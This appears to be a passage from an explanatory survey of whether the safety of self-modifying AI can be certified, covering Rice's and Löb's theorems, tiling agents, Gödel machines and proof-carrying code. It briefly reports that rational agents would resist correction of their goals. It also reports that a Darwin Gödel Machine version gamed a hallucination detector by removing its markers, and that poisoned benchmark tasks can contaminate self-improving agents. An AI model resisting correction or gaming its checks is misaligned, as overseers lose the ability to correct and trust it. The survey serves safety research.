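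Suppose the gate gives each proposed change a safety score. Scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. If the chances of false approval over a million rounds can add up to no more than 1, the gate can approve only one unsafe change in a million. Its threshold must then be about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, or 3.75 above the safe average, and only about 87 safe changes in a million score that high. A gate that approves only changes it can prove safe makes no false approvals, so it needs no such threshold. If it can find proofs for half of the safe changes, it approves 500,000 in a million.

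These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the averages were five standard deviations apart, the fallible gate could approve about 60% of safe changes, more than the proving gate approves. A gate that can prove half of all safe changes safe may also be much harder to build than a good classifier.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a working system that leaves the underlying AI model unchanged and modifies only a small added component and the code around the model. Each modification must pass a statistical test, and all the tests share one fixed allowance for error. Sengupta notes that tests of this kind can only select among behaviours that the unchanged model already produces.

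### Must a system stop changing before anyone can certify it?

Gumbau Mezquita, writing in June 2026, considers a slightly different problem. An algorithm looks at the present program and has to determine in advance whether the next update will preserve a property P. His theorem covers update rules that meet these conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, their updated versions also compute the same function as each other.
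- A program that never answers any input lacks P, and its updated version lacks P too.
- At least one program has P and loses it in the update.

For any such rule, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update changes whether the program has P.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. This property is semantic, because the rule treats programs that compute the same function alike, and non-trivial, because the program that never answers keeps its status and the program that loses P doesn't.

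Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will have P, even if we know that the present version has it. He also concludes that lasting safety can be certified automatically only once a system has stopped changing what it computes. By his definition such a system is no longer general, so only narrow AI can be certified this way.

His own example shows that the conclusion about the next version doesn't follow from the theorem. In it, P is the property of answering every input. The update rule keeps a program's answer to the input 0 and makes it run for ever on all other inputs. No updated version has P, so any program that has P loses it when updated. An algorithm that always answers "no" therefore correctly decides whether the next version has P. The only undecidable question here is whether the present program has P.

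### A program that never settles and never breaks its rule

His conclusion about lasting safety is false as stated. Let a program have property P if it returns an answer for every whole number n and never returns one above 100. We start with the program f<sub>0</sub>, which returns the remainder when n is divided by 50. The update rule turns any program into one that runs the old program on n and changes its answer. If the old answer is below 50, the new program adds 1 and returns the remainder after dividing by 50. If the old answer is 50 or more, the new program returns 200.

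After t updates we have the program f<sub>t</sub>(n) = (n + t) mod 50, where "mod 50" means the remainder on division by 50. Given the input 7, successive versions return 7, 8, 9 and so on up to 49, then 0. We can prove that every version has P:

1. The program f<sub>0</sub> answers every input with a number from 0 to 49.
2. If one version does so, the next one does too, because it adds 1 and takes the remainder on division by 50.
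3. By induction, every version answers every input with a number from 0 to 49, which is below 100.

The system never settles, because every update changes the answer to every input. Its functions repeat after 50 updates, but the proof doesn't depend on this. Suppose the new program instead returns 1 for the input 0 and, for any other n, returns the old program's answer to n − 1, still replacing answers of 50 or more with 200. If the first program always answers 0, version t returns 1 for inputs below t and 0 for the rest. No two versions are the same, and they all have P.

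The rule that adds 1 also meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. It changes only a program's answers, so two programs that compute the same function still match each other after the update. A program that never answers still never answers after the update. A program that always answers 60 has P, but its updated version always answers 200.

For this rule, his conclusion about the next version happens to be true. For any machine M, there is a program that answers 60 if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. This program has P whatever M does, but it keeps P after the update only if M never halts. So even among programs known to have P, no algorithm can always decide which will keep it. We can still prove that the sequence starting from f<sub>0</sub> keeps P forever.

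Some practical designs also keep a proved property while the system keeps changing. *SEVerA* (2026) attaches a contract to each call to an AI model. If the model's outputs break the contract, the system uses a fallback that its developers have proved correct. The contract therefore holds for every setting of the model's parameters, so the model can keep learning without invalidating the guarantee.

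### What remains in dispute

Gumbau Mezquita would probably reply that adding 1 to a number is nothing like how a general AI would rewrite itself. In his view, a general system's update rule is unrestricted. He grants that his theorem may not apply if developers limit the rule to a small, fixed set of changes, but says this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

This reply can't save the conclusion as it stands, because the counterexample meets every condition in the theorem, which doesn't require the system to be unrestricted. He could add that condition, but "unrestricted" could mean two things. If the system may *adopt* any program, no theorem about computation is needed to show that nobody can guarantee its safety, since it may adopt an unsafe one. If it may only *propose* any program, a sound gate can still control which proposals take effect.

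He also objects to gates because checking takes time, so a system that starts running its new version straight away will run for a while without a certificate. That is true, but the system can wait for the result before switching. The delay may matter very little for a warehouse that updates at night, while a system that has to adapt within seconds might not be able to wait.

He also argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and so would need its own supervisor, without end. This is a serious problem for a supervisor that has to work out on its own what the other system will do. A gate that requires proofs has an easier task, because checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), for instance, agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems,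 but they can't change the part of the system that runs Lean, which alone determines whether a theorem counts as proved. Lean checks the agents' proofs and not their goals, but a gate for goals would divide the work in the same way, with the agent finding the proofs and a fixed program checking them.

His objection to testing is stronger. If the gate tests inputs 0 to t in round t, he can construct a system whose version t is right on exactly those inputs and wrong on all others. This system passes every test but is never safe. Adding more tests each round doesn't help, as long as the number stays finite and the system can predict which inputs they cover.

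He then extends this to every verifier that finishes, arguing that none of them can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the program. The three-step proof about f<sub>t</sub> covers infinitely many inputs and versions without anyone having to run them.

So the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much less capable a system would be if it could adopt only changes that come with a proof, rather than any change at all. By Gumbau Mezquita's definition, a system that gives up unrestricted self-modification is no longer general. But neither that definition nor computability theory settles whether such a system could still run a warehouse or do scientific research.

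### Settling without a known date

Even if a system is certain to stop changing, nobody may be able to tell when it has stopped. Lu studies procedures that may revise their answer but always settle on a final one. Suppose we want to know whether a machine M halts. We begin with the answer "no", run M one step at a time, and change the answer to "yes" if M halts. The answer changes at most once and always ends up correct. But as long as it is "no", we can't tell whether it is final.

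Lu proves that no algorithm can name, for every procedure that is certain to settle on an answer, a time after which the answer will never change. This holds even for procedures that change their answer at most once. If an algorithm could always pick a moment when the current answer was correct, we could use it to answer the procedure's question directly, and the halting problem would be decidable.

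The agents A(M, w) behave in the same way. They follow the aisle rule until M halts on w, and then ship as fast as possible. Each agent changes its goal at most once, so its goal is guaranteed to become stable. This guarantee doesn't help the warehouse staff, because the stable goal may be the dangerous one, and no algorithm can give, for every such agent, a date after which it won't switch.

This also makes it harder to use Gumbau Mezquita's exemption for systems that have stopped changing. Developers would first have to know that the system has stopped permanently, and a year without changes doesn't establish that. They would need a proof about the update rule, and that kind of proof can also cover a system that keeps changing.

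Lu's experiments suggest how misleading a lack of change can be. A simulated learner worked out a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions, and had to decide when it could do without the teacher. One method was to stop after two checks in a row found no change in the learner's predictions. In one setting, where nine-tenths of the inputs came from a narrow range and the rest from the full range, this method stopped too early in 193 of 600 trials, leaving the learner wrong more than 2% of the time. In each of the other two settings, it stopped too early in only 4 of 600 trials.

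Lu gave another learner a list of questions and a guarantee that their answers determine the whole rule. The learner asked between 8 and 16 questions, depending on the size of the problem, and then stopped. In all 1,800 trials, the rule it learned was correct on every possible input.

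## Can an agent prove that its successor will keep its goals?

A gate protects the warehouse's aisle rule only as long as no update changes the gate. A system that keeps improving itself may eventually try to replace the gate with a better one, and it must use its own reasoning to judge the replacement. The new gate is part of a successor, which is a new or rewritten agent that the current one builds to act in its place. The goal survives only if the agent prefers successors that keep it and can tell which ones will.

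### When an agent prefers to keep its goal

Omohundro argued informally that a powerful agent would try to keep its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three agent designs. At every step in their model, an agent picks an ordinary action and the utility function or policy (the rule that selects its actions) that it will use from the next step on.

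Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and earns a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score. Whether it does so depends on how it judges the future:

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change would affect its later moves? | What it does with the bug |
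|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | Types the command |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Has no preference, so it may type the command by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Leaves its utility function alone |

The realistic agent predicts that a version of itself satisfied with any result would play chess badly, which its current utility function scores poorly. Everitt and colleagues prove by induction that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version also chooses optimally by the original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. Handing control to a version that would choose worse after some possible observation lowers the agent's expected score now, so an optimal agent never does it.

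Like Omohundro's argument, this gives the agent a motive to keep a bad goal as well as a good one. A realistic agent with a badly chosen utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its utility function gradually, it would want to turn the learning off. The theorem also does not rule out the agent making the chess program report wins that never happened, because this tampering changes what the agent observes, not its utility function.

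### Small mistakes that grow

No real agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices are always within a small amount ε of the best available. It shows that such an agent can lose almost everything by modifying itself.

The trouble comes from discounting, which means giving later rewards less weight. Suppose the warehouse program can earn one point per step, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before. A perfect future is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10 points. Let ε be 0.01 points, and suppose a successor would work perfectly for 66 steps and then stop permanently. Judged from today, the lost steps are worth 10 × 0.9<sup>66</sup>, or slightly less than 0.01 points, so the program may accept this successor. Judged from step 67, the same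 lost steps are worth the full 10 points.

A program that can't modify itself chooses again at every step. At step 67, it would lose 10 points by stopping work, far more than its errors allow, so it would carry on. With self-modification, the possible loss at step t grows exponentially, as ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, until it reaches the maximum, where γ is the discount factor (0.9 here).

Tětek and colleagues found that other kinds of error don't grow like this. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too strong a preference for early rewards, self-modification doesn't increase its loss, because the agent still rejects every change it judges harmful. For example, an agent whose utility function is off by at most 0.01 points per step loses at most 0.2 of the 10 points.

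These are worst cases, and the model assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it. A typical agent might do much better. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, so a motive to keep the goal isn't enough for an agent that makes even small mistakes.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Even an agent with the right motive has to work out what its successor will do. If the warehouse program could calculate every decision its successor would make, it would gain little by building a better planner. The agent therefore faces the same problem as someone studying an irreducible system, because it can't find out what the successor will do without doing about as much work as the successor.

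People also have to reason about systems whose exact outputs they can't predict. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, and could conclude that it was searching for winning moves and was good at finding them. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee what much more intelligent minds will do.

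The agent tries to prove a statement that covers all the successor's possible actions at once, such as "for every command b, if the successor gives b, then b is safe". It doesn't try to prove which command the successor will give, as in "the successor will send robot 3 to aisle 9, which is safe".

Earlier proofs of this form, such as the proof that the number of particles in the billiard-ball automaton never changes, rely on something simple that the system does at every step. For a successor that reasons, the obvious candidate is that it acts only on what it has proved. If today's program trusts proofs, it seems it should trust a successor that relies on the same kind of proof.

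### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that rules out this trust. Let T be a formal system that can express basic facts about programs and proofs, such as ZFC, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

So T can show that a proof of φ would be reliable only when it can already prove φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

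1. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ". Let T* be T with the extra axiom "φ is false".
2. In T*, φ is false, so T* proves that T has no proof of φ.
3. If T has no proof of φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency. So T* is inconsistent.
5. This means that T contradicts "φ is false". Therefore T proves φ.

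### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose today's program, A0, makes a change only if it has a proof in T that the change is safe. A proposed successor, A1, has a better planner and gives a command only after finding a proof in T that the command is safe.

1. A0 can read A1's code and prove that if A1 gives a command b, then T proves "b is safe".
2. To approve A1, A0 has to get from there to "b is safe", for every possible b.
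3. That requires A0 to prove, in T, "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, A0 can prove this only for commands that T already proves safe.

Let b be the command "send robot 3 into aisle 4", given when the sensors report a person there. T can prove that b is unsafe. To show that A1 will never give this command, A0 has to prove that T contains no proof that b is safe. T would then have proved its own consistency, which it can't do unless it is inconsistent.

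So A0 has to reject A1, even though anyone who trusts T can see that A1 is fine. For the same reason, it has to reject an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted agents that approve very similar successors, which in turn approve similar successors, like a tile repeating across a floor.

### What the obstacle does not block

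The obstacle arises because A0 tries to infer that a command is safe from the fact that A1 has proved it safe. A0 can avoid that inference if A1's code checks each command before sending it. Suppose a final routine compares every command from A1's planner with the sensor readings and drops any that would send a robot into an occupied aisle. A0 can prove in T that this routine works and that no other part of A1 can send commands. It can then approve A1 without judging A1's proofs, so the planner could reason in T, in a stronger system or by guesswork.

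The Löbian obstacle rules out only one way of certifying a successor, so *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in saying that it forbids "full certification of a structural successor". The paper settles for approximate trust over a limited period. Amin is more optimistic about proofs in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. She argues that if every change a system makes to itself must come with a proof, we can prove properties of the whole system even though it can inspect and rewrite itself.

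A0 can also conclude that b is safe if A1 gives it a proof, because A0 can check the proof. The obstacle concerns proofs that nobody has found yet.

But a direct proof needs a property that some routine can check for each command. A routine can check the aisle rule this way, but not a claim such as "This new layout will cause no injuries over the next year". An agent may build a more capable successor because the successor can judge such things better, and to rely on that judgement the agent does need some kind of general trust.

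### Weaker successors

The simplest fix is to have each agent reason in a weaker system than its builder's. Suppose T<sub>0</sub> is ordinary mathematics, T<sub>1</sub> is T<sub>0</sub> plus axioms stating that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, T<sub>2</sub> adds the same kind of axioms about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that reasons in T<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T<sub>99</sub>, because the axioms of T<sub>100</sub> include the missing step, that whatever T<sub>99</sub> proves is true.

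This works for 100 handovers. The hundredth successor reasons in T<sub>0</sub> and can't approve another agent like itself. Starting from a higher number only postpones the problem. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, although the purpose of rewriting was to build a better reasoner.

Löb's theorem implies that a single system that includes the axiom that its own theorems are true proves everything, including "0 = 1" and "every command is safe".

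### Counting down from an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric version lets every agent in the chain use the same system. In simplified form, it adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. For each statement φ(κ), it also adds the axiom that if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. An agent acts only if it can prove that its action leads to κ safe steps.

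Now A0 considers a successor A1 that follows the same rule:

1. A1 will act only on a proof that its action leads to κ safe steps.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom tells A0 that A1's action leads to κ − 1 safe steps.
3. A0 checks for itself that the present step is safe. Together with the κ − 1 steps after it, that makes κ.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

So A0 can prove that handing over to A1 leads to κ safe steps, and it approves A1. A1 can approve A2 by the same argument, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

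If T's theorems are true, then whatever the new system proves about κ is true for every whole number. This follows by induction because the added axioms have no effect when κ = 0, and if all the theorems hold for one value of κ, the axioms hold for the next. Reasoning from outside the system, we can therefore conclude that the chain of agents is safe forever. The agents themselves can't reach this conclusion or even prove that κ is greater than 0.

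That matters little for a safety property such as the aisle rule, but it causes trouble with liveness properties. "This order ships within κ steps" is false when κ = 0, so no agent in the chain can prove it.

Other repairs have a different problem with liveness. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest ones lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. Suppose each version of the warehouse program can either ship an order itself or hand over to a successor that it trusts to get the order shipped. If every version hands over, the order never ships, even though each handover looks fine to the version that makes it.

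### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) avoids the obstacle by having the agent prove something slightly different. In his toy problem, a program is either offered chocolate or shown the code of a possible successor. The program and every successor in the chain should accept chocolate when offered it.

Payor's first bot accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor, and every chain of successors that follows from it, will accept chocolate. By Löb's theorem, the bot can't prove this about itself. Payor then changes the definition so that a program is good if it accepts chocolate and T *proves* that each successor it accepts is good. The new bot accepts any program it can prove good.

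The bot can now accept a copy of itself, because the copy accepts chocolate and accepts a successor only when T proves that the successor is good. The bot only has to show that these proofs will exist, not that its successors' successors are good. People who trust T can supply the missing step and conclude that every program in the chain accepts chocolate.

Payor says the idea is at least 13 years old and the result is brittle. The bot rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, rather than for the proof itself, although anyone who trusts T would consider that successor just as safe. Still, the result shows that a gate that requires proofs can approve its own replacement, at least if the replacement applies essentially the same test.

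### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could also give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about what a system can prove, doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a reasoner that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without paradox, as long as it accepts a tiny uncertainty about their exact values. However, no computer could feasibly run it.

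In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an impractical but working algorithm for logical induction. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted, such as "the trillionth digit of pi is 7". It treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market and keeps adjusting them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake.

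Logical inductors come to trust their future selves. As Payor describes it, if a logical inductor learns that its later self will give a statement a probability of 90%, its own probability tends towards 90%. This trust is a probabilistic substitute for "if I prove it, it's true", and Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out.

The trust holds only in the limit, after the reasoner has run for long enough. Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs "can be almost anything". In the long run it makes only finitely many large mistakes of the relevant kind, but we can't tell when it has made the last one. Lu's procedures have the same drawback, because they always settle on an answer but no one knows when. A warehouse where a single mistake can kill someone needs a guarantee that applies from the first day.

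### When an agent has no reason to change

Demski and colleagues return to the question from the first part of this section, but for agents that can't predict their own later choices. They prove several theorems about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Any plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already decided everything doesn't have to trust anyone.

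Their main theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time. The agent knows the rule it will use to choose later, but not what it will choose, as Vingean reflection requires. Under five assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself either. One is that a self-modification can change the response to only one situation. Another is that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the principle they set out to respect.

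A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by ε, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, so the error doesn't grow as it passes through the proof. But according to the paper, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for all self-modifications at once. In Tětek and colleagues' example, a constant error of 0.01 points was enough to lose everything, which suggests why this condition matters.

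These theorems require more than goal stability. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes a hypothetical environment that rewards an agent for doing the hamster dance. If the agent is slightly unsure of the steps, it does better by rewriting itself as a program that has them built in, and its goal stays the same. Agents with no reason to change are therefore only one kind of agent with a stable goal, and probably not the most useful kind.

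### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does its ordinary work while searching for proofs in a formal system that describes its hardware, code, environment and utility function. It rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more expected utility than continuing the search. It may change any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

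A Gödel machine may even change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful according to its present one. Schmidhuber emphasised this in a passage quoted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the machine is a realistic agent that requires proof. Their example of a useful change is switching to a faster program that behaves in essentially the same way.

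The Löbian obstacle affects larger changes, such as a rewrite that produces a new proof searcher, which will then make rewrites of its own. The machine has to show that those later rewrites will be good. It might argue this from the fact that the new searcher will have proved them good, but Löb's theorem blocks this argument. It can still approve the new searcher if it finds a direct argument, for example that the searcher will find the same proofs sooner.

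In practice, to prove that a change to a large AI program will be useful, the machine needs an accurate formal description of the program and the world it works in, and nobody has one.

### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2025, still rewrites itself but no longer requires proofs. It is a coding agent built around a language model that stays fixed. The agent proposes a change to its own code, and the system tests the new version on a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, from which the system picks parents for later versions. On SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software faults, its score rose from 20% to 50%.

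Other projects take the same approach. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines the Darwin Gödel Machine and two similar agents, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents. It finds that an attacker who plants poisoned tasks in the benchmark can contaminate the agents that improve themselves on it. Replacing proofs with tests therefore gives whoever writes the tests some influence over how the agent changes.

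The agent can also learn to beat the test. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their system from claiming it had used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detection program looked for.

Requiring a proof might not have prevented this. If the utility function had been the detection program's score, a Gödel machine could have proved that removing the markers would raise the score, and would then have removed them. It would have kept its goal unchanged, like Omohundro's chess robot that adds to its own count of wins.

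The theorems about motives don't help much here either. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent chooses which version will replace it, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine a test score mostly determines that choice, so a version that wanted to protect its goal would have little influence over it. Moser and colleagues also give an example in which updates raise the measured score while the true score falls, and they point out that such a decline doesn't require any change of goals.

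## Which design restrictions make a guarantee possible, and what do they cost?

No method can prove what an arbitrary program will do, but developers can restrict a program's design until the property they care about becomes provable. Each restriction takes away some ability, and some take away much more than others.

### Programs that always halt

The most direct response to the halting problem is to build only systems that halt, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and the AI's output and determines whether the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every AI whether the judge would accept all of that AI's outputs. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build the guarantee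 into the architecture, which should also force the system to halt.

An ordinary neural network already halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. An AI agent may not, because it runs the network in a loop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps, or a built-in parameter that gradually moves the system into a final state it can't leave.

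They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward that grows with time. If no reward can exceed 100 and the penalty after t hours is e<sup>0.1t</sup>, after about 46 hours the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain. They say this guarantees halting, but it only gives the agent a reason to halt. An agent that plans badly might carry on anyway, whereas a counter it can't tamper with will stop it regardless.

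### Why halting is not enough

Melo and colleagues are wrong to claim, without a further condition, that making halting decidable "also ensures the decidability of other non-trivial properties", alignment in particular. For any machine M and input w, let P be the program that takes a whole number t, runs M on w for t steps, and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise.

1. P halts on every input, because it never runs M for more than t steps.
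2. If M never halts on w, P returns 0 for every t.
3. If M halts on w after s steps, P returns 1 whenever t is at least s.
4. An algorithm that could decide, for every such P, whether it always returns 0 would therefore solve the halting problem.

All of these programs always halt, but if an output of 1 sends a robot into an occupied aisle, no algorithm can determine which of them are safe.

The missing condition is a limit on the inputs. The network in Melo and colleagues' own example takes inputs of exactly L bits, so we can run it on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and show each result to the judge. A limit on inputs isn't enough by itself either, because a program with only one possible input may still run for ever.

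With both conditions the question is decidable, but the check quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. At a billion inputs per second, checking every 40-bit input takes about 18 minutes. Checking every 80-bit input, which holds only ten characters of text, takes 38 million years. Melo and colleagues give 2<sup>80</sup> as an example of a tractable limit, and a million computers working at that rate could check that many cases in 38 years.

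They also argue that checking one finite computer requires a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. That is true if the only method is to go through every state. But the one-page proof that the billiard-ball automaton never gains or loses a particle covers grids of every size, and verifiers for neural networks can sometimes check a whole region of inputs at once.

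Forced halting also limits what the program can do. A warehouse has to operate for years, so a program that halts every night must start again in the morning. If it remembers what it learned the day before, the days form another endless loop, and we need an inductive invariant that carries over from each day to the next. Erasing its memory every night makes each day the same finite problem, but then the program can't learn from one day to the next.

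### Does Trakhtenbrot's theorem close this route?

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting designs to finite, halting systems only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a computer's memory cells and their contents at each moment.

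The proof again uses the halting problem. For any machine M, we can write a sentence describing a complete record of a halting run, which must begin with the starting tape, follow M's rules at each step, and contain a halting state. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure that satisfies the sentence. Otherwise no finite structure does, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M runs for ever.

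Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But the theorem is about all sentences, and the warehouse's developers need to prove only the one given by their program and rule. Some sentences are easy to prove for every finite structure. For example, "If the orders stand in a queue, one of them is last" is true of every finite, non-empty queue, and we can prove it by adding one order at a time. It is false of some infinite queues, so the proof depends on the queue being finite. Developers can look for a similar proof that the aisle rule holds for every memory size.

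He would reply that a system which modifies itself may end up in any configuration, so its guarantee has to cover them all. If an update changes the program, the sentence to be proved does change, and someone must prove the new one or prove something about the update rule. A gate that requires proofs handles this case, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't make that any harder.

He also warns that checking even one fixed finite structure can take an impractical amount of computation. This too is a worst case across specifications, and he acknowledges that many are easier to check.

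### Languages in which every program halts

Developers can also guarantee halting by using a total programming language, in which every program halts on every input. Such languages usually let a routine call itself only on a smaller part of its input, such as a list without its first item, so the calls must eventually end. The proof checkers Coq and Lean are built around languages of this kind.

A warehouse program is supposed to run indefinitely. The computer scientist David Turner, who argued for total languages in 2004, proposed allowing programs that produce an endless series of responses, as long as each response takes a finite time. Such a program is guaranteed never to freeze.

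Total languages can't express everything. In particular, no total language that can do basic arithmetic can express its own interpreter:

1. Number the programs in the language that take and return whole numbers. Suppose the language could express an interpreter I, where I(p, n) is the output of program p on input n.
2. Then it could also express the program D(n) = I(n, n) + 1. Let d be the number of this program.
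3. By the definition of D, D(d) = I(d, d) + 1. But I(d, d) is the output of program d on input d, which is D(d).
4. So D(d) = D(d) + 1, which is impossible.

An interpreter for a total language always halts, because every program it runs halts, but it can't be written in that language. An agent written in a total language therefore can't run every possible successor in the same language to completion. It can still run any successor for a fixed number of steps, and if the limit is 2<sup>200</sup> steps, no real computer will ever reach it.

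So the loss of ability is small in practice. The effort is a bigger drawback, because programmers have to write every loop so that the compiler can verify that it ends. The guarantee is also modest. The program P, which runs M for t steps, is easy to write in a total language, so it is still undecidable whether a program in such a language always returns 0.

### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues also propose a restriction that is more useful than forced halting. Developers start with a finite set of parts that they have proved to have some property, and a finite set of ways to combine parts that preserve it. A single proof by induction then shows that all of the infinitely many systems they can build this way have the property, however large they are.

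This works well for halting, since running one halting program after another gives a halting program. Other properties can be lost when parts are combined. For example, if two parts never output a number above 100, each can still output 60, and adding their outputs gives 120.

The warehouse has examples of both kinds. Suppose every robot has its own controller, which checks the sensors before sending the robot into an aisle. If each controller alone keeps the aisle rule, then all of them together keep it, because every command has passed a check. But suppose the rule is that two robots must never be in the same aisle. Two controllers may find aisle 4 empty at the same moment and both send their robots in, even though each would have kept the rule if it had been the only controller.

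To apply this method to an AI system, developers would need ways of combining parts that preserve the property they care about. Melo and colleagues plan to apply it to language models, but they don't identify operations that preserve alignment. Even with such operations, the method would exclude some systems that have the property, as every sound checker does.

### A core that updates cannot change

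Developers can keep one part of a system fixed and let everything else change. Suppose the warehouse's planner may rewrite itself, but every command has to pass through a small core program. This core is like the final routine that lets an agent approve a successor without judging its proofs. As before, we have to prove that the core drops any command that breaks the aisle rule and that no other part can bypass it. We also have to prove that no update can change the core or the permissions that prevent a bypass.

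By induction, the aisle rule then holds through any number of updates. We don't have to prove anything about the planner, so we never have to reject an improvement to it because we lack a proof. A kernel such as seL4 can enforce the permissions.

The drawback is that the system can't improve the core. If the warehouse replaces its floor sensors with cameras, people have to write a new core and prove it correct. The core can enforce only rules it can check in the time available. It also doesn't protect the rest of the goal, since the planner could rewrite itself into a program that never ships anything.

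A core can also be physical. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips because of the current and can't be stopped by argument. Young proposes these limits because a concept like harm is ambiguous, so any finite specification of it will leave something out, and a physical limit caps the damage from those gaps.

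For example, a robot that weighs 500 kilograms and moves at 2 metres per second has 1,000 joules of kinetic energy. If its gears limit it to 0.3 metres per second, it has 22.5 joules. The gears enforce this limit even if the planner is malicious and the sensors are broken. They also make a 60-metre trip take 200 seconds instead of 30. Young presents the approach as a concept under development and a complement to safer software. Safer software does seem necessary too, because a slow robot can still block a fire exit.

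### Updates that carry their own proofs

A fixed core can check the code of an update instead of the commands it later produces. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee described a way for a computer to run code from a stranger safely, which they called proof-carrying code. It works like this:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy.
2. A fixed procedure reads the code and works out a logical condition which, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
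3. The code's author finds a proof of this condition and attaches it to the code.
4. Before running the code, the owner's computer works out the condition again and checks the proof.

Suppose the policy lets an update write only to rows 0 to 49 of a table. The update contains the instruction "if n is below 50, write to row n", where n is a whole number that is never negative. The condition to prove is that whenever n is below 50, n is between 0 and 49, which is trivial. If someone removes the test from the code, the condition becomes that n is always between 0 and 49. This is false, so it has no valid proof and the computer rejects the update. The owner doesn't have to trust the update's author, because tampering with the code or the proof can never get unsafe code accepted.

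Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages to pass on. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed with no further checks.

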